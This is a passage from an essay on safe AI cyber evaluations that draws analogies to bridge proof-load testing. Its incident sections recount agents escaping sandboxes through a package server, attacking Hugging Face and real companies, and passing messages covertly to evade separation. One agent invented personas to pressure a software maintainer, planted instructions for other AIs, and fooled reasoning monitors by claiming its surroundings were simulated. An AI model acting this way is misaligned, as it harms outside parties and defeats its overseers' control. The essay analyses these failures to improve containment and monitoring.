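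The biological stand-in remains harmless however well the participants do, but the same isn't true of an isolated network. An agent in a cyber test is supposed to find software flaws and get past barriers, and its sandbox is a barrier made largely of software. A strong wing doesn't weaken the steel frame around it, but a model that is better at breaking into computers is also better at escaping its sandbox. The sandbox is therefore least reliable for the models that most need testing. CSIS notes that models in an OpenAI evaluation got out through a previously unknown flaw.

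Distance doesn't help much either. A blast weakens as it spreads, but an attack program works as well on a computer in another country as on one in the next room. Cutting every physical connection would be a better equivalent of water, because it wouldn't depend on the model failing to find a software flaw. But it would be expensive for a large model, because the many servers it runs on would have to be inside the isolated network.

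Isolating a test from the internet might also change its result. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. An agent that can't look up a manual or download a common tool may do worse than it would in a real attack. Evaluators can put copies of manuals and tools on the isolated network, but they have to guess which ones the agent will look for. CSIS accepts that safe tests can't fully reproduce real settings, and after the recent escapes, it thinks evaluators shouldn't try to make them do so. It asks evaluators to state what their tests leave out.

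Two habits from pressure testing would still help. Evaluators should search a simulated network for forgotten routes to the internet, the equivalent of trapped air, because one such route can carry more risk than everything else on the network. When they switch off a model's refusals, they could add a safeguard like SLAC's temporary relief valve, such as a separate control that blocks all traffic to addresses outside the test.

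The lower test pressure for gas also suggests that evaluators could reserve their heaviest elicitation, with refusals removed and a large budget, for networks with no outside connection. If a test needs the internet, they could keep the model's refusal training and watch the agent as it works. The drawback is that they would never test a model with both unrestricted internet access and no refusals, which is what a criminal with a modified open-weight model would have.

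## The 2026 evaluations in which agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had reached the real internet and acted against companies or people there. In each test, a capable model with reduced safeguards had a route out of the sandbox. AISI had provided the route on purpose, Anthropic did not know it existed, and OpenAI had tried to block it.

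### OpenAI: separate sandboxes and a shared server

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a specified software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. Agents were instructed to use only that flaw. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

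Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used previously unknown flaws in this server to get out. When one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, the network controls still kept it off the internet until it got around them through the package server.

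The sandboxes all shared this server, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned channel, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

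These counts are probably close to correct, because the investigators could trace nearly all of the sampled messages to particular agents. Their explanation of why the agents acted is less certain. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR found errors in their reading and could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

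The tasks themselves were part of the problem. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, which make up 22% of the benchmark. OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the channel, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

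Part of that gap may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks. Agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the channel more often, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. These larger budgets made the test more dangerous as well as more severe.

### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It eventually found four incidents, involving seven runs, all in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and Anthropic says neither knew until its review in July.

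In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked the real company that shared the target's name. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company. The model then got into that company's database.

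An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic's later assessment. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

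The models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and needed no skill to leave the test environment. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how strong a sandbox needs to be, because a much weaker model could have left this one too.

Irregular says that the scenario with the coinciding name affected a few of its customers, not only Anthropic, and that the real company's website lacked several common protections, which made it easy for most leading models to attack. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

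### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and the other two to one run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being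 specifically instructed to.

AISI has found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test, and AISI says several attempts came close to succeeding. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

AISI decided to allow internet access when models were weaker and it judged the risk acceptable. It admits that it did not reassess the risk soon enough as models improved. NASA made a similar mistake before Apollo 1, when years of safe work with pure oxygen had made the rehearsal seem routine. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to restrict this one.

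### What the tests had in common

The barrier to the internet failed in a different way in each case, but the tests shared several faults:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified flaw | None on where to look for the flag | None on what to do online |
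| Faults in the tasks | Many were probably impossible | Some targets were out of reach | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Extent | About 700 agents in the attack | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs |

A simple inspection would have caught Anthropic's open connection. Mechanics check which valves are shut before filling a pressure vessel, and somebody could likewise have tried to load a public web page from inside the sandbox before the first run. The same check would not have helped OpenAI, which had tested and validated its sandbox, because its agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server.

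Unsolvable tasks create a hazard that load tests don't have. An overloaded beam breaks, which ends the test, but an agent that can't complete its task may keep trying other routes until its budget runs out. The later routes are likely to be further from what the testers had in mind. OpenAI describes its difficult tasks as lacking a safe exit. Impossible tasks only partly explain why agents went out of bounds, though. In some of AISI's runs, agents did so even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

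Testers also left limits unstated. According to Out-Law's account of the institute's technical report, AISI had never explicitly told its agents what they must not do on the internet. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic's prompts created a worse problem by wrongly stating that there was no internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat any real company it encountered as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet would have still applied if somebody left the connection open.

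Still, clear instructions are a weak barrier. OpenAI's agents knew they were supposed to use only the specified flaw, but METR found that they discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

The stand-ins also had links to the real world. Besides the company name that matched a real one, a document in the Mythos 5 exercise referred to a package on a real public registry. This would have been harmless on a sealed network, but with the network open, following the fictional company's documents led the model to a real service. Testers could search their scenarios for every name, address and service that exists outside the test, and replace or block each one.

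Finally, all three organisations had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, but the models were not the low-refusal versions developers sometimes use. Anthropic says its models still had their safety training, and METR's understanding is that neither OpenAI model was a version trained only to be helpful. The agents therefore still had much of their ordinary training against harmful behaviour when they went beyond their tasks.

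### Sizing a sandbox before the test

Engineers can size a blast wall in advance because the stored energy it has to withstand doesn't depend on the strength they are measuring. In a cyber evaluation, however, the sandbox has to withstand the same ability that the test measures.

Testers can't know beforehand what a model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. Anthropic makes the same point about its own incidents, explaining that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows the model's abilities.

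To choose a strong enough sandbox, testers need an upper bound on the model's ability before they start, but even a finished capability test gives only a lower bound. This problem weakens inability arguments and also affects the safety of the tests meant to support them.

Unlike fragments from a burst vessel, an agent can also search for gaps in its containment. If fragments hit a wall evenly and a hole takes up a thousandth of the wall's area, about one in a thousand will go through. A large evaluation gives many agents the chance to search for a hole. If the agent in each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does so in 20,000 independent runs is 86%, although on average only two will.

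If two agents find a way out of a sandbox but can't communicate, only those two get out. In OpenAI's tests, agents shared what they had found, and hundreds of others used it. A sandbox for a large evaluation therefore has to withstand the best discovery any agent makes, and testers who estimate the risk from a typical run will underestimate it.

This problem is most serious in cyber evaluations. In a written biology test, knowing about viruses doesn't help a model get out of the sandbox, so the test is more like the pressure vessel, although the same model may also be good at hacking. The problem also doesn't explain all of the 2026 incidents, since Anthropic's and AISI's agents found the connection open. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but adds that this may stop being true as models get stronger. OpenAI's experience suggests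 that it has already stopped being true for some models.

### Building for a stronger model than expected

One response is to use several barriers. Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI now says that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls. For risky tests, it is adding two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of computers.

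Barriers are hard to make independent, because the same unknown ability threatens all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is ordinary and gets past any given barrier 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is exceptional and gets past 50% of the time. On average, each barrier lets the model through 5.9% of the time. Someone who assumed that three barriers were independent would cube that figure and expect an escape about once in 4,900 tests. The true chance is about 1 in 80, nearly all of it from the exceptional model, which gets through all three one time in eight.

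More barriers still help, especially if they depend on different things. Two firewalls may share a flaw, but a firewall combined with a person watching the agent, or with a network that has no cable to the outside, is less likely to fail all at once. Watching probably needs the most work. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the labs quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

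Another response is to assume that the model is stronger than anyone expects. OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may use an unknown flaw to compromise any single computer, service or workload. Testers can also proof-load the sandbox before the evaluation begins by asking the model to escape from it, under supervision and without internet access. This works as an overload because a model focused on escaping should strain the sandbox more than one working on another task.

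Even if the model fails to escape in 299 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that it escapes less than 1% of the time. In an evaluation with 20,000 runs, a 1% rate would mean 200 escapes. The number should be lower if few agents try to escape during the real evaluation, but the calculation also assumes that the model did its best in the trial.

The trial itself tests a dangerous capability, so it needs containment too. Anthropic suggests running it inside a second sandbox. But that sandbox would also need testing, as would any sandbox around it, until testers reach a barrier that software can't cross, such as a missing cable. For most evaluations, testers will have to stop before that point and accept some risk. Looking for sandbox flaws is still worthwhile. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although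 none had led to a break-in to an outside system.

An agent can't misuse a service it has no way to reach, so evaluators can restrict access without estimating the model's ability. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package server from the environment for these tests, and AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time they want it.

It is hard to recognise what counts as an affordance. OpenAI had withheld internet access but supplied a server connected to the internet. It had also unintentionally given each agent thousands of potential collaborators and several days to find them. Testers should therefore check what each service can reach, what agents can write to it and who else can read it. A separate, read-only copy of the packages for each sandbox would have let OpenAI's agents install software without sharing anything.

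Isolation makes a test less realistic, as Irregular warns, but lost realism is easier to deal with than an escape. Testers can run the isolated version first and connect the network only if the result leaves an important question unanswered.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and configuration around the model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that the targets were simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

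Irregular also blames the set-up and sees nothing particularly notable in how any one model behaved. It has a commercial reason not to criticise its customers' models, but blaming its own environment must have been inconvenient too.

The best evidence for this side comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that surround it in ChatGPT, so the set-up can greatly change what a model does. Because OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind, the result may not predict how well the same protections would work against other kinds of misbehaviour.

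By the end of August, Anthropic had come to blame both poor operational security and two faults in the models. In its later assessment, it gives more weight to the faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

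The details are less reassuring than the first account suggested. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned that assumption. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to publish its package despite clear signs that the internet was real. The revised account makes Anthropic's own products look worse, which is some reason to trust it over the original.

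AISI's figures also suggest that the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, while five other models had no out-of-scope runs in 44 between them. If all six were equally likely to go out of scope, all nine such runs would have been Mythos 5's by chance only about once in 900 times. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly among the models. But the set-up alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

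OpenAI's case fits the operational explanation least well. Nobody had left access open by mistake, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part for that reason. OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned and also faults itself for not extending its product safeguards to internal tests.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) calls the conduct in AISI's test "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher never intended. The term fits all three cases, since investigators found no sign that the agents began with aims unrelated to their tasks. It is also consistent with both explanations, because a badly worded wish and a reckless genie can each contribute to the result.

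Flawed tasks may have contributed during training as well as testing. OpenAI found that its research model had been rewarded during training for probing its surroundings, particularly when expected tools were missing or broken, and that it probed more often as training went on. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A model may learn from faulty training tasks to look for ways around obstacles, and then encounter one in a faulty test task.

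That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning did not become more common over the training runs Anthropic examined. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, which should help because most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that made the models.

On the whole, the set-up and the models both seem to have been necessary for agents to reach real systems, just as the crack and the brittle steel were both necessary for the F-111 failure. Most of the models AISI tested stayed within bounds even though they had internet access, and Mythos 5 could not have reached a public registry from a sealed network.

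Testers can improve their containment without first settling the dispute. The *Orion*'s owner added beams meant to stop the crane from falling backwards, whatever made it lose its load. AISI similarly thinks sandboxes should hold without relying on a model to refrain from testing their boundaries.

But nobody can be sure that a sandbox will hold against a model of unknown ability, so the model's restraint still has some value as a second barrier. Anthropic argues that Claude should behave well even when the other safeguards fail. The low-refusal versions that developers use for testing may have less restraint, which is a good reason to give them the strongest containment.

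## Loading in steps, stopping in time and checking for damage

Barriers limit the harm if a specimen breaks, but bridge engineers also try to stop the test before the bridge breaks, because they hope to reopen it. They add the load in steps, take readings at each step, and decide in advance which readings will end the test.

### How engineers load a bridge

Engineers have tested several Dutch bridges by pressing on the deck with hydraulic jacks, placed between the deck and a steel beam held down by counterweights. The jacks let them raise the load a little, hold it and take it off again.

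Lantsoght, Yang and colleagues developed a loading procedure by testing concrete beams in a laboratory (*Beam Experiments on Acceptance Criteria for Bridge Load Tests*, 2017). They approached each new load level in steps of 2 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 200 kg, and checked the readings after every step. Then they lowered the load to a small baseline that kept the sensors engaged and returned to the same level three more times, checking after each cycle. The beam's response had settled by the fourth cycle, so more repeats would have added little. One beam went through 42 cycles at eight load levels before it broke.

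Engineers unload between steps to check that the structure springs back, as a sound one should. If some of the deflection remains, cracks may have stayed open or steel may have stretched permanently. In Italy, engineers usually apply the load in two to four steps, and the deflection left afterwards must not exceed 5% of the peak, according to Bertola and colleagues. A deck that sags 10 mm must therefore return to within 0.5 mm of its original position.

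Under Spanish rules for new bridges, engineers may continue loading a reinforced concrete bridge if it keeps up to 20% of its movement after unloading. If it keeps between 20% and 40%, the result is doubtful and they apply the same load again before going any higher, and if it keeps more than 40%, they stop.

Someone also needs the authority to end the test. Under the American Concrete Institute's rules for buildings, a licensed design professional decides whether to continue if cracks appear or the deflection exceeds the calculated value. If there are signs that a sudden shear failure is close, the test must stop, and the structure has not passed.

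### Choosing the stop criteria

A stop criterion is a measured sign, fixed before the test, that loading must end. Lantsoght and colleagues found that many existing criteria were arbitrary or had more to do with a bridge's durability than with how close it was to breaking. Under their own criterion, the test stops when the calculated stress in the steel bars inside the concrete reaches 65% of the steel's yield strength. Bars stressed beyond their yield strength don't spring back fully when the load is removed.

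Few owners will let anyone chip away the concrete to put a gauge on the steel, so engineers calculate how much the concrete surface will have stretched by then:

strain limit = (h − c) / (d − c) × 0.65 f / E − strain from the bridge's own weight

Here h is the thickness of the deck, d is the depth of the bars and c is the depth of the part in compression, all measured from the top. The steel has yield strength f and stiffness E. The first fraction is slightly more than one, because the bottom surface stretches a little more than the bars above it.

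For the Ruytenschildt Bridge in the Netherlands, f was 282 MPa and E was about 200,000 MPa, so at the limit the steel would stretch by about 0.92 mm per metre. This corresponded to 1.06 mm per metre at the surface, but the first span's own weight had already caused 0.04 mm of that. A gauge one metre long could therefore lengthen by 1.02 mm before the engineers had to stop. The German guideline instead sets a fixed limit of 0.6 or 0.8 mm per metre, depending on the concrete, less the effect of the structure's own weight.

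The same steel stress gave a maximum crack width of 0.19 mm. Lantsoght and colleagues also stop if the bridge loses more than 25% of its stiffness, if cracks stay too wide after unloading, or if the shape of the deflected deck changes from one load level to the next.

A useful criterion must give warning well before the structure breaks, without repeatedly ending tests on sound bridges. Lantsoght and colleagues checked the first requirement against specimens loaded until they broke, and the second against bridges that had undergone proof tests undamaged.

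### The Ruytenschildt Bridge and four pilot tests

The Ruytenschildt Bridge dated from 1962 and was due for replacement, so researchers could load it as heavily as they liked. *Stop criteria for proof load tests verified with field and laboratory testing* (Lantsoght, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the tests on two of its spans. The first carried 3,049 kN, about 310 tonnes, and showed distress but did not break before the researchers ran out of counterweight. The second was loaded to a maximum of 3,991 kN, and its steel yielded and a pier settled.

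The first of the proposed stop criteria to be reached was a change in the shape of the deck, at 62% of the maximum load in the first span and 65% in the second. Stopping at those loads would have left the engineers a comfortable margin.

The German criteria did much worse. The limit on how wide a crack could remain after unloading would have stopped the tests at about 16% and 10% of the maximum load, while the limit on how much a crack could widen under load would never have stopped them. In the first span, the gauge was on a crack that hardly opened while the damage developed elsewhere. Lantsoght and colleagues therefore want cameras or optical fibres that cover the whole critical area.

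None of the proposed stopping criteria would have ended any of four pilot proof tests early, though on the Halvemaans Bridge the deflection grew faster than expected in the last step and just reached a limit. These results are encouraging, but on some bridges a criterion might end a test just before the target load. Engineers estimated that the proof load on the Zijlweg viaduct, another of the four, was 46% of the load that would have broken it. On laboratory beams, the first criterion was reached at 42% to 61% of the breaking load.

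At a third site, the De Beek viaduct, engineers loaded only the first span because the second, which was the critical one, crosses a motorway. This kept the public safe, but they had to assess the weaker span by other methods.

### Why shear is harder to catch

A concrete deck that is about to break in bending usually gives plenty of warning, because its steel stretches, its cracks widen and it sags. In shear, a sloping crack can open between the load and the support and break the deck almost at once. The German guideline bans load tests on structures that might break in shear. But about 600 Dutch slab bridges have doubtful shear strength, so the ban excludes many of the bridges that most need testing.

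Engineers can't always predict how a bridge will break. At the Ruytenschildt Bridge, researchers positioned the load to cause a shear failure, but the bridge failed in bending.

*Flexure and Shear Stop Criteria for Proof Load Testing of Reinforced Concrete* (Zarate Garnica, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest attempt at a warning. Much of a slab's shear resistance comes from bits of gravel that stick out of the two faces of a crack and catch on each other. They catch less well as the crack widens, so one of the indicators is the shear stress multiplied by the crack width. The criteria are arranged like traffic lights. Green concerns cracking that may affect durability, yellow means engineers should take more care with the next step, and red means they must not add any more load.

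In narrow laboratory strips, one of the red signals came on at an average of 88% of the breaking load, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the signal would come too late in about one test in 15. In wide slabs, it came on at only 44%. Zarate Garnica and colleagues recommend combining the signal with an indicator based on a different theory of shear. That should help, but both indicators depend on measurements of the same cracks, so a badly placed sensor could make both unreliable. Nobody has yet used the system in a proof test on a real bridge.

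### Four warnings at OpenAI

The agents in OpenAI's 2026 evaluations gave more warning than a slab in shear. OpenAI's technical report records four occasions on which its staff or monitors noticed something wrong:

| Date | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the shared package server as a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
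| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which staff traced to agents in the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server had crashed, and somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and then blocked it entirely |

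The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. The staff who handled that alert had worked out that agents were using the server both to leave messages and to move through the network, but they had no rule that made either discovery a reason to stop. OpenAI says its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

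The discovery on 5 July was like finding a bridge still bent after unloading, because the agents had left behind an unauthorised user account, new storage areas and plug-ins that could run commands. OpenAI removed a password that all the agents shared and blocked the routes they had used. At first the repairs seemed to work, as three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents reached the internet again within about a day of the evaluations resuming, and they later exploited other flaws in the same server.

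A Spanish bridge engineer who got a doubtful reading would have repeated the same load before going further. OpenAI could have restarted with a few closely watched agents, although the agents might not have found the remaining flaws in a short trial.

The alert on 19 July came from activity against OpenAI's own systems that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff connected the two the next day, when they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July.

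Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models, but found another version still in use on 29 July.

### An hour at AISI and months at Anthropic

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour. But by then, agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days.

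AISI's general security monitoring caught the traffic, since the evaluation itself was not monitored. This was partly luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic's tests gave it no alert. It began reading old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything. The January incident was not found until August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

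For its later and much wider search, Anthropic first used software to look for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The software flagged 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. This software search is simple enough that testers could run something like it during an evaluation. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of at least ten hours, so even an hourly check could have interrupted them. Reading the records months later is too late for that, much like checking a bridge's strain gauges only after it has reopened.

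### Signs that should stop an agent

The best stop criteria for an agent would be events that rarely have an innocent explanation and that testers can detect without guessing what the agent intended. If a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public address should end it. That rule would have worked for Anthropic, whose staff believed the test was offline.

AISI had allowed internet access, so it would have needed narrower criteria for stopping, such as an agent opening an account, sending somebody a message or using Tor. At OpenAI, good signals to stop would have been an agent storing files on a server meant only for downloads, or an administrator account appearing that no employee had created. Staff eventually removed 22 such accounts.

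A network scan is a good criterion only when it reaches addresses outside the exercise, because hacking exercises require agents to scan their targets.

Testers could also borrow the yellow light. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board on hard tasks and long runs, so testers could look more closely when an agent has run for a long time without progress, even if it has not yet broken a rule.

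The criteria should not depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing. A strain gauge avoids this problem because it measures the bridge directly, although it can still be placed on the wrong crack. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Other monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

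False alarms are a serious problem when bad runs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every bad run but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. In the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, it would have raised about 141 false alarms and six real ones, so only about one alarm in 25 would have been real. People who handle these alarms every day may start to dismiss them without checking.

One remedy is to make the first response less disruptive by pausing a run instead of ending it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. Testers should also check, as Lantsoght and colleagues did, that their criteria are met when a test goes wrong and not met when it doesn't. They can do this by replaying the records of runs that went wrong and of many that did not. AISI already has 10 runs of the first kind and 112 of the second from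 one evaluation, which is a small sample but more than bridge engineers started with.

Some stopping criteria will have to work automatically. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. If that happens overnight, a person who checks the records each morning will see it too late to stop it.

### Adding affordances in steps

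Evaluators could also raise the load in a test gradually. They might begin with a few agents, a small token budget and no connection to any shared service. After a batch of runs, they would shut everything down and look for anything the agents had left behind. If they found nothing, they could add one affordance, such as access to a package server, and repeat the batch. They would then introduce larger budgets, more agents and limited internet access in separate steps.

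Evaluators should increase the number of agents in a separate step. A message board is useless to a single agent, so a trial with one agent would not have revealed the cooperation that made OpenAI's incident so serious.

Each step would need many more repeats than the four cycles used on a beam, because an agent may misbehave only once in hundreds of runs.

Removing an affordance does not always make a test milder. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. It kept looking for a way to do the task and tried to attack the package server, one of the few tools it could reach. Four days later, another agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. The note was the first post on what became the message board.

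Taking away a tool that an agent needs may lead it to put more pressure on everything else it can reach, whereas taking a truck off a bridge never adds strain. The lowest step should therefore contain only tasks that testers have already solved with the tools provided. Testers should also run a separate trial whenever they remove a tool.

### When a proof load weakens the survivor

A proof test can weaken a bridge that passes it. Zarate Garnica and colleagues report that in the Delft experiments, previously loaded slabs broke at an average of 88.7% of the load that fresh slabs carried. This figure probably overstates the damage from a careful proof test, because the Delft researchers often tested the same slab several times and kept loading until it broke in shear.

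The evidence from beams is less clear. In the 2017 experiments, a second test lengthened the cracks left by the first, and the beam broke suddenly in shear at 232 kN. The other end of the same beam, which had no earlier bending cracks, broke in shear at 196 kN. These results show that visible cracking is a poor measure of lost strength, but not that the cracks strengthened the beam, because the tests on the two ends used different loading procedures.

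A proof test that slightly damages the surviving bridges may still be worthwhile because it rules out the weakest ones. In the earlier example, the bridge has an average strength of 100 and the proof load is 80. The chance that the bridge breaks in service is 1 in 360 without a test and 1 in 17,000 if it survives the test undamaged. If the test reduces every survivor's strength by 11.3%, as in the Delft slabs, the chance rises to about 1 in 840. If the reduction is 15%, the chance is 1 in 360, the same as without a test.

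Glass and ceramics show how this kind of damage happens. A crack in glass can grow slowly under a load too small to break the part, especially in damp air. Its speed is roughly

crack speed = A × (load / breaking load)ⁿ

where A depends on the material and its surroundings, and n is about 20 for ordinary glass. At 90% of the breaking load, the crack grows at 12% of the speed it would reach just before the part breaks. At half the breaking load, it grows at about a millionth of that speed. Nearly all the damage therefore happens near the peak of the test. As the crack grows, the breaking load falls, which makes the crack grow faster.

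A glass part may hold the proof load until the end and then lose a little more strength while the load comes off, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that it could carry the same load again. Engineers can reduce this loss by holding the load briefly, unloading quickly and testing in dry conditions. Bridge engineers mostly hold the load for longer and repeat it, because they need time to look for damage.

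This sort of crack growth does not strengthen any part. A batch of parts is safer after the test only if the benefit of removing the weak ones outweighs the harm to the rest. If nearly all the parts were sound before the test, it will remove very few and may weaken many of the others.

An overload can help or harm a metal part. It can leave the metal ahead of a crack in compression, which slows the crack, or leave the metal in tension, as it did around the F-111's fuel vent hole.

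### What one run leaves for the next

An evaluation doesn't wear out a model, but it can leave damage in the systems around it. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model searched the package server, found parts of a signing key and some code for forging passes that earlier agents had left there, and used them to make themselves administrators. AISI's agents similarly reused accounts that an earlier agent had created.

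Leftovers like these also distort the measurement. An agent that starts with somebody else's keys may get much further than it could by itself, and its score will then overstate its ability. If testers clean up and repeat the run, the same model may get a different score.

Clearing the servers is not enough if a model has trained while a flaw was open. OpenAI trained its research model while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the package server. The July rebuild blocked the old methods, but agents running that model soon found they could leave messages in folder names instead.

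OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs that produced the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had increased sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the message board a more obvious idea. That seems likely, though the first agents to use the board had thought of it without any such example. OpenAI later stopped training and running the model and others derived from it.

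Test questions can leak as well. One of OpenAI's agents uploaded a private archive of CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, to a public site in five encrypted pieces. Another OpenAI agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. If readable copies end up in training data, later models may be trained on the answers.

Suppose a model can complete 40 of 100 tasks by itself, and solutions to 20 randomly chosen tasks have leaked. If it can use all of those solutions, its expected score rises to 52. Testers who know about the leak may blame it for a high score that the model reached without the leaked solutions, so a leak can be unsafe even though it makes the model seem more dangerous than it is. Testers also can't compare new models with old ones, which they would need to do to set a safety margin from past results.

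If engineers crack a beam and scrap it, the damage goes with it, and the next beam is no more likely to crack. But what an agent leaves behind can outlast its run and help a model that was not part of the original test. It also gives later agents more access or knowledge, whereas a crack only weakens the beam.

Evaluators therefore need to inspect the surroundings as carefully as bridge engineers inspect the deck. They could list every file, account and password before a batch of runs, check the environment against that list afterwards, and delay the next batch until they can explain each difference. They could then rebuild the environment with new passwords and ask a fresh agent, with no outside connection, to search it for anything they missed. They would also need a record of which model versions trained while a flaw was open, so that they know which ones to withdraw or retest. They should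 also keep some tasks that no agent with a network connection has seen.

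## When the tested system can tell, or guess, that it is being tested

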